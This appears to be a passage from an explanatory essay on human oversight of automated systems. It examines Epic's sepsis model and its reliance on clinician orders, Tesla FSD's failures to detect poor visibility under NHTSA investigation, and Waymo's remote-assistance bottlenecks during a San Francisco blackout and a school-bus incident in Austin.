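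Kamran and colleagues tested whether Epic's model had this problem, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. (A blood culture looks for bacteria, and lactate often rises in severe illness.) They then evaluated the same model with three different cut-offs:

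| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model did no better than chance before the first order. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

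A different explanation is that any model performs poorly early in a hospital stay, when the record contains little data. To test this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Lack of data therefore probably accounts for some of the decline in Epic's model, but that model's AUROC fell further (0.15 against 0.09), which suggests that it also relied on clinicians' actions. The study covered only one medical centre, and Epic replied that organisations that work differently had reported benefits for patients. Results for the first version did vary, from 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

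This kind of error is hard for a clinician to catch. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, an alert appears, and the doctor takes it as confirmation. Even if the doctor checks every value behind the alert and finds them all correct, the alert is weak evidence because it partly repeats the doctor's own opinion. When a reviewer's own decisions are among the inputs, the share of errors the reviewer catches (*d* in the test for when review is worthwhile) is lower than it seems.

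### When COVID-19 changed the patients

In spring 2020, nurses at Michigan reported that the model was producing too many alerts. The hospital turned the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, describe the problem as distribution shift. The fevers were real and staff recorded them correctly, but the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

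Alerts also increased outside Michigan. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts in four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

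The researchers point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain some of the change. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from changes in who was admitted, how ill they were or how well the model worked. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the number of false alerts among the extra ones is unknown.

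Michigan had a good reason to turn the alerts off in any case, because even accurate alerts take up time an overstretched ward may not have, and hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. A nurse who checked a single alert would have seen a feverish patient who might well need attention. The problem became clear only when nurses compared many alerts, and a committee had the authority to act on their reports.

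### The revised model

The results above describe the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022. In August 2025 it reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second.

The second version combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients. The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), by Wong, Currey and colleagues, which covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

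The improvement mostly remained when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC for those scores was 0.80 to 0.90, and the correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site. This is the strongest evidence that the new model's alerts can give clinicians information they don't already have.

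False alarms remain common. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Their published rates give these approximate results for every 1,000 visits:

| Health system | Threshold | Sepsis cases | Patients flagged | Flagged with sepsis | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 190 | 25 | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 148 | 38 | 26 |
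| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 84 | 21 | 14 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 54 | 11 | 7 |

At Michigan, the new model would flag about as many patients as the old one did in the 2021 study, but it would find 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and selected different patients. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

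The figures also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a complete blood count in their record, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. This is a harsh measure, since no model could give much warning of sepsis that is present almost on arrival, but a hospital should know that these patients have no reliable score.

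Clinicians' behaviour also affects which patients meet the researchers' definition of sepsis. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only after clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help to make itself correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model was introduced. The definition also tends to date sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the definition. A warning that comes only a few hours before the patient meets it may therefore be too late to help.

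Hospitals have alternatives, and Wong and colleagues name three with generally higher published accuracy: COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch. Those results come from different hospitals and patients, so they do not establish which model would work best on a given ward. COMPOSER can respond to distribution shift by withholding a prediction when a patient's data look too different from its training data. No trial has yet established whether Epic's second version saves lives, and the 2026 validation was not designed to test this.

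### Device review for sepsis software

The FDA treats sepsis alarms as medical devices even when they use only hospital records, because they give a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slide presentation, 2026).

The FDA also considers how urgent a prediction is. In another of its examples, the agency does not intend to enforce its rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts a problem in the next 24 hours. Because the inputs are identical, the American approach in these cases is closer to a rule based on harm than its input criterion suggests.

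The sepsis example does not name a product, but it describes what Epic's model does. Hospitals adopted the first version without an FDA review, and in 2021 Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such tools. The FDA has reviewed other companies' products as medical devices. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through its route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. It has also cleared blood tests such as Cytovale's IntelliSep, which examines white blood cells instead of the hospital record.

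Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 items, including vital signs and laboratory results, to place a patient in one of four risk groups. It is authorised for patients who already have an order for a blood culture because a clinician suspects sepsis. This explicit condition deals with the problem that Kamran and colleagues found, because the doctor knows that the software is helping to assess an existing suspicion and did not flag the patient independently. However, it cannot alert anyone to a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

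### Validation, monitoring and the bedside check

A clinician needs to check each sepsis alert before treating the patient, because automatic treatment based on the first version's alerts would have given unnecessary antibiotics to most of the patients it flagged. But reviewing alerts doesn't help the 44 patients per 1,000 who have sepsis and never trigger one. Reviewers also can't easily notice when an alert reflects their own suspicion, or when fevers across the hospital start to indicate something different.

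Local validation addresses more of these problems. A hospital can run a model without showing its scores to staff, then compare the scores with what happened to all patients, including those who never triggered an alert. It should count only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, or it may buy software that only flags cases doctors are already treating. Results from another hospital are a poor substitute. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of using 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

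A validation can go out of date, so hospitals also need to monitor the model. Even a weekly count of alerts would have helped in 2020. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients triggering alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, and had reached 15% two weeks after them. Finlayson and colleagues warn that new diagnostic codes, a more sensitive laboratory test or a routine software update can also alter what a model receives. These changes are easier to miss, because if one made the scores too low, there would be fewer alerts and nurses would have little reason to complain.

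The potential harm justifies having oversight, but this case suggests that the source of the inputs should determine the type. Untreated sepsis was as dangerous in March 2020 as in January, and is as dangerous at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the relationship between the records and the patients differed. A hospital with limited staff should therefore validate the model on its own records before turning on the alerts, and then regularly review the sepsis cases that the model missed.

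## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

No one handles a car's camera images before they reach its software, so they avoid the human distortions that can affect hospital records, such as those caused by doctors' suspicions and billing habits. Sunlight, fog and dust can still distort them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, depends on these images and on a driver who must take over when they are not good enough. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes that happened while FSD was in use and the cameras' view was poor.

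### The driver and the warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but despite its name it is a driver assistance system. The driver must watch the road at all times and correct the car's mistakes, however well the cameras can see. This level of oversight is based on potential harm, since a mistake at speed could kill someone.

Tesla's cars used to monitor the road with both cameras and radar, which detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them. In an answer to an earlier NHTSA investigation, Tesla described collision warnings and automatic emergency braking that used both. In mid-2021 the company began to move to cameras alone. It also introduced *degradation detection*, a system's own check on whether its sensor data is still good enough to rely on. It should detect when glare or fog has impaired the cameras and alert the driver in time to respond.

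Degradation detection adds oversight that depends on the source of the inputs. Few people can watch an uneventful road closely for hours, so the system alerts drivers to pay full attention when the inputs are at their worst. In the test for when review is worthwhile, fog raises *p*, the chance of a wrong action, and the alert should raise *d*, the share of errors that the driver catches. If the software fails to recognise the fog, *p* still rises but *d* does not. *d* may even fall, because a driver who has seen the alert work before could take its absence as a sign that the cameras are fine.

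### What the regulator found

The investigation began with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency first described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It has since narrowed this to a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

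By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same document opened an *engineering analysis*, the second and more detailed stage of a defect investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in 2024, and includes six more recent crashes that may be related.

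Tesla had already been developing an update to degradation detection since 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and the update would apparently not have changed the other six. NHTSA said in March that its concerns extended to the updated system, and that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

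Nine crashes are very few for a fleet of 3.2 million vehicles, and people without driver assistance also crash in fog, but the small number isn't reassuring. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in poor visibility, either. Tesla says that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have demanded proof (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). Even if that figure is right, FSD could still have a poor record in fog, because so little driving takes place in fog that crashes there would barely affect the overall figure.

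NHTSA has not concluded that FSD is defective. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*.

### How early an alert has to come

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for information. The seventh asks what the system does when visibility falls, and breaks the answer into four intervals:

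- from the moment an obscurity, such as a fog bank, first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- from first detection until any alert to the driver;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for these times for each condition and each level of severity that would make the system hand over control. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Another request covers Tesla's research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. Together these figures would show whether a driver had a realistic chance to act.

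Tesla has not published them, but a rough calculation with assumed values shows why they matter. At 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), a car covers 29 metres every second. Suppose a stationary truck blocks the lane, FSD does not slow down, and the driver reacts to the alert and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. An attentive driver might take 1.5 seconds to react, and one who has been looking elsewhere might take 3.

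| Alert before the car would reach the truck | Distance left | Impact speed, 1.5-second reaction | Impact speed, 3-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 2 seconds | 58 m | 57 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 seconds | 87 m | 34 mph | 65 mph |
| 4 seconds | 116 m | Car stops in time | 47 mph |
| 5 seconds | 145 m | Car stops in time | 12 mph |

The attentive driver needs about 3.6 seconds to stop in time and the distracted one about 5.1, so an alert one second before impact comes too late for either to stop.

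The software also needs time to recognise the dust and issue the alert. If a dust cloud first comes into view 200 metres ahead, with the truck at its near edge, the car would reach it in 6.9 seconds. The system must issue the alert within 3.3 seconds to leave enough time for the attentive driver, and within 1.8 seconds for the distracted driver.

An alert also comes too late if the system waits until it has trouble seeing a particular object. In fog that limits the cameras to 50 metres, a car travelling at 65 mph would reach a truck 1.7 seconds after it came into view. The system therefore has to respond to the fog itself, and the safest response may be to slow down without waiting for the driver. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds could stop within 50 metres from about 40 mph.

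The form of the alert matters as well as its timing. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, such as too many false alerts, which teach people to ignore a chime. The agency has asked Tesla for its reason and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

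What drivers expect of FSD affects how closely they supervise it. NHTSA says the crash reports indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website does say, in a footnote in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision.

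### When the cameras have to judge themselves

Some camera failures are easy for software to recognise. Mud on a lens blocks the same part of every image, and direct sun can turn part of a picture white. Thin fog or dust is harder to detect, because it can leave a plausible picture of the nearby road while hiding everything beyond it. An empty road and a road with a truck hidden in the haze may look almost the same, so the software could classify the path as clear when the image doesn't show enough of the road to establish that.

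This is the central weakness of oversight that relies on a system to assess its own inputs. The software must detect poor visibility from the same images that fail to show the truck, so it tends to miss both at once, and the driver gets no request for help when help matters most. A more sensitive check would catch more of these cases but would also produce more false alerts.

Monitoring after the fact can have the same weakness. The agency does not explain what Tesla's labelling limitations were, but a company that searched its logs only for crashes in which the car had recognised poor visibility would miss every crash in which the car failed to recognise it. The agency's July request avoids this problem by counting a crash if the vehicle detected reduced visibility, a later assessment found it, or a customer alleged it.

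A patient who doubts a glucose sensor can check it against a separate meter. The nearest equivalent in a Tesla is the driver's view through the windscreen. This check is imperfect because human eyes also depend on visible light, so fog that hides a truck from the cameras will often hide it from the driver too. But the driver can still judge how bad the visibility is without relying on the car's software, and can slow down in thick fog even with no truck in sight. This only works if the driver is paying attention before any alert arrives.

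### What a second sensor would add

Engineers can also build the separate check into the car by adding a second sensor. Suppose the camera and the second sensor each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times lower than with the camera alone.

Fog that blinds both sensors removes most of this gain. If half of each sensor's misses happen in such fog, each still misses 1,000 out of a million hazards, but both miss the same 500. The other 500 misses are independent, so they add less than one joint miss. The second sensor therefore only halves the number of hazards the car fails to detect.

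More generally, if *m* is the chance that each sensor misses a hazard and *s* is the share of its misses that have a shared cause, the chance that both miss is approximately

s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²

With *m* at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Hazards that both sensors miss, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| All | 1,000 |

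If two sensors share a cause for even 1% of their misses, they fail together eleven times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The pair still fails only about one-ninetieth as often as one sensor, so a second sensor can be well worth having.

The benefit of adding a second sensor depends largely on its type. A second camera with the same view would share nearly all of the first camera's misses in fog. Radar complements a camera better in these conditions. Its waves are a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so most of them pass through fog that scatters light. Sun glare does not affect it. Radar produces a coarse picture and picks up misleading echoes from bridges and signs, but these weaknesses mostly differ from a camera's.

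Musk based his case for removing radar on those weaknesses. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote in messages that Electrek published, arguing that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. In the same exchange, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that such radars were already available and are now common.

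The argument about noise has some merit. Suppose each sensor also gives a false alarm on one stretch of empty road in 1,000. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something will make nearly twice as many false stops as a car with one sensor, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. If it brakes only when both agree, false stops become rare, but it misses about two hazards in 1,000, twice as many as with one sensor. The regulator has asked whether a similar trade-off exists in Tesla's present system, where changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility may also have led the cars to miss more real hazards.

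The noise argument is weaker against using radar only to warn the driver. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of them is wrong. The disagreement is a good reason to slow gently and alert the driver, though the car need not brake on the radar's evidence. A false alert takes only a moment of the driver's attention, as long as it does not happen so often that drivers stop responding.

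During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but acknowledges that it does not know the contents. The title alone is weak evidence, but if Tesla's own tests showed fewer missed vehicles with radar in fog or glare, they would be much stronger evidence than any calculation with assumed rates.

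### Tesla's changes and the unanswered questions

Tesla's main technical answer is to get more out of the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates degradation from glare. The claim appears in the notice closing the first stage of the investigation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Judging by the name, the system works from the light the sensor measures instead of a processed image. This could recover detail that ordinary processing loses when the sun is in the frame. It is less promising for fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens, and Tesla's statement was only about glare. The agency has asked for the test results and a list of cars with the update.

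In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but gives no starting figure. Tesla also says the new version chooses more appropriate speeds in bad weather. If it does so reliably, that may help more than a better alert, because drivers need less warning at lower speeds, but the system must still recognise the bad weather first.

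The same release has a display called Reality View, which recreates the surrounding street on the car's screen. According to Musk, a model with one billion parameters generates the picture as video (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*). Some owners have found that the display shows a clear road in thick fog. The Chinese article *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (极果, 2026) explains that the software extracts outlines of vehicles, lane lines and buildings from the foggy images, then draws the scene without the fog. It also says that the display and the driving system use the same software to interpret the camera images.

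If that is right, the display is not an independent check on FSD. If the shared software misses a truck, FSD could plan a path without accounting for it, and the display could show a convincing picture of a clear road. Reality View can still help drivers who also watch the road, because seeing a truck through the windscreen that is missing from the screen gives them an obvious reason to take over. But DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, objects that the feature invites drivers to watch the screen instead of the road.

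Tesla's answers to the July letter would settle several of these points. They were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", individual crashes and false braking. The answer on the four intervals was still due in August. By early December 2026, no public version of the answers had appeared, and the agency had neither closed the investigation nor announced a recall.

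The public may never see the most useful figures. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, and Tesla did so for an entire response in 2025 (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise a similar concern about redacted federal crash records, although nothing ties those three crashes to poor visibility. When such information is withheld, drivers must oversee a system whose blind spots only the company and the regulator can study.

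Some of Tesla's cars no longer have a driver to warn. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. A passenger cannot take over when fog comes down, so the car has to slow, stop or ask remote staff for help. It can do so in time only if it detects that its cameras have lost visibility.

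## Waymo's remote helpers during a blackout and beside a school bus

A driverless car has no driver to warn, but it can send a question to a person elsewhere, who answers while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. This is called *remote assistance*. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on it when its cars meet something ambiguous. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent questions at once that the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, three weeks later, the answer came in time but was wrong.

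### How a request works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote helpers, and most described a similar arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, explains that helpers can advise Aurora's driverless trucks about an unusual road closure but cannot drive them. Tesla, however, lets its staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

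According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its agents answer requests from the cars but do not watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which goes to a free agent with the right training. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The answer arrives on average in "a matter of seconds", and the agent then rejoins a pool to wait for the next request. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an answer arrives, and that they can reject an answer. In one of its examples, a car waited before taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route.

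According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

These figures don't show how busy the agents are. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo also withheld its records of incidents involving helpers, calling them trade secrets. It argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its driving software, since the cars resolve most of them alone. That is reasonable, but staffing depends on how many requests the agents have to answer. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could give 8,400 an hour. The fleet's cars together drive about 24,000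 miles each hour, so the published figures are compatible with anything from almost no human help to an answer about every three miles.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. In some cases, though, a car first sent a request to a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

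According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, its cars met some dark traffic lights from noon onwards without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose far above normal and answers slowed, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to give the figure, citing trade secrets.

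*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The blackout had therefore overloaded the staff who took the city's calls as well as those who responded to the cars. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

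### Why enough staff became too few

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Waymo has not published the figures needed, so the ones here are assumptions. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, so 70 agents can give 140 answers a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 70 requests a minute, or one per car every 43 minutes, which leaves half of the agents free on average. The requests come from unrelated causes in different cities, so they rarely arrive close enough together to occupy every agent, and almost no car has to wait.

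Then a blackout affects 400 cars in one city. The rest of the fleet still needs half of the agents, which leaves 35 to give 70 answers a minute. How many cars get stuck depends on how long each one can drive before it has to send another request:

| Driving time between requests | Time to get an answer | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 19 |
| 5 minutes | 43 seconds | 50 |
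| 3 minutes | 2 minutes 43 seconds | 190 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes 43 seconds | 260 |

In the third row, the agents release 70 cars a minute and each car drives for three minutes between requests, so 210 cars are moving and the other 190 are stopped. The number of stopped cars almost quadruples from the second row to the third, although each car drives only two minutes less between requests. Extra requests use up the agents' spare time at first, but once that is gone, every extra request lengthens the queue.

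Waymo had little trouble during the afternoon and then a sudden backlog, which fits this pattern but doesn't confirm the numbers. The blackout may also have slowed each answer, because a dark, crowded intersection is hard to judge on a screen. If answers took 45 seconds instead of 30, the number of stopped cars in the second row would rise from 50 to 167.

A real queue can be worse than this one. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for ordering and assigning requests could make delays spiral. He also noticed that some taxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting for an answer.

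The trouble comes from a shared cause, as it does with two sensors in the same fog. In the test for when review is worthwhile, the blackout raised *c*, the cost of a check. A confirmation normally takes a few seconds of an agent's time, but that evening it could also delay everyone behind the waiting car, including an ambulance crew. The danger of a mistake at any one dark traffic light had not obviously changed since the early afternoon, when the same checks caused little trouble.

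Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but would not have cleared the streets at once. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service.

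What a car does while it waits therefore also matters. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than the one Waymo uses. If a car could get out of the way by itself, a slow answer would do much less harm, and Waymo would need fewer spare agents for emergencies.

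### Replacing a person with outage data

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out and notify its cars. When they meet dark traffic lights there, "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city officials at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights, so that staff can act sooner.

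Some assumed numbers show why the mark is useful. Suppose that one traffic light in 10,000 is out on an ordinary day, and that a car's cameras fail to detect the lamp in one of every 10,000 working lights, perhaps because of glare. A light that looks dark then has about an even chance of working, so it is well worth asking a person. In a blackout that has put out 90% of the lights, that chance falls to about one in 90,000, and a human check would add almost nothing.

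This depends on the mark being right. If power has returned but the region is still marked, the chance goes back to one in two, and the car no longer asks a remote helper. It would still stop and check for crossing traffic before moving, which prevents many crashes, but drivers with a green light would not expect it to pull out.

Removing the mark too early makes the cars start sending requests again while the lights are still out. This could easily have happened in December, when the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's filing doesn't specify whether the marks rely on the electricity company, the cars' own observations or staff. Whatever the source, a wrong mark affects every car in the region, while an agent's mistake usually affects one car.

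Waymo could limit this risk by continuing to send a small share of the requests to agents. In the third row of the table, the 400 cars would send about 133 requests a minute if none had to wait. If one in 20 went to an agent, the agents could easily answer the seven or so they received each minute, and would soon notice if the lights in a marked region were working again. Cars that detect working lights could also report them automatically.

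The remedy covers only blackouts. After an earthquake, cars might need help with cracked roads, fallen cables and crowds, and a list of areas without power would resolve few of those problems. The San Francisco agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, and to test them in exercises with the city. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, it declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

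### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

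Three cars drove past the bus while the Waymo waited. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent was wrong. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, not overseas, and Waymo puts the typical delay to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the bus is standing still. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, looked too quickly, or thought the signals were inactive because other drivers were passing.

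The NTSB had not published a finding on the cause by early December 2026, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the agency has concluded. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

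A software fault can cause this too, as well as a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to fix a fault that let them stop for a school bus and then set off again before its lights or stop arm had been switched off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo installed it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although citations depend on somebody recording the offence, and American schools close for much of the summer.

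### The answer as an input

In Austin the car had already done the right thing, and human oversight made the outcome worse. The agent's "No" was another input to the car's software. Like a glucose value that a nurse copies into a chart, it came from a person who was relying on certain information and could make a mistake.

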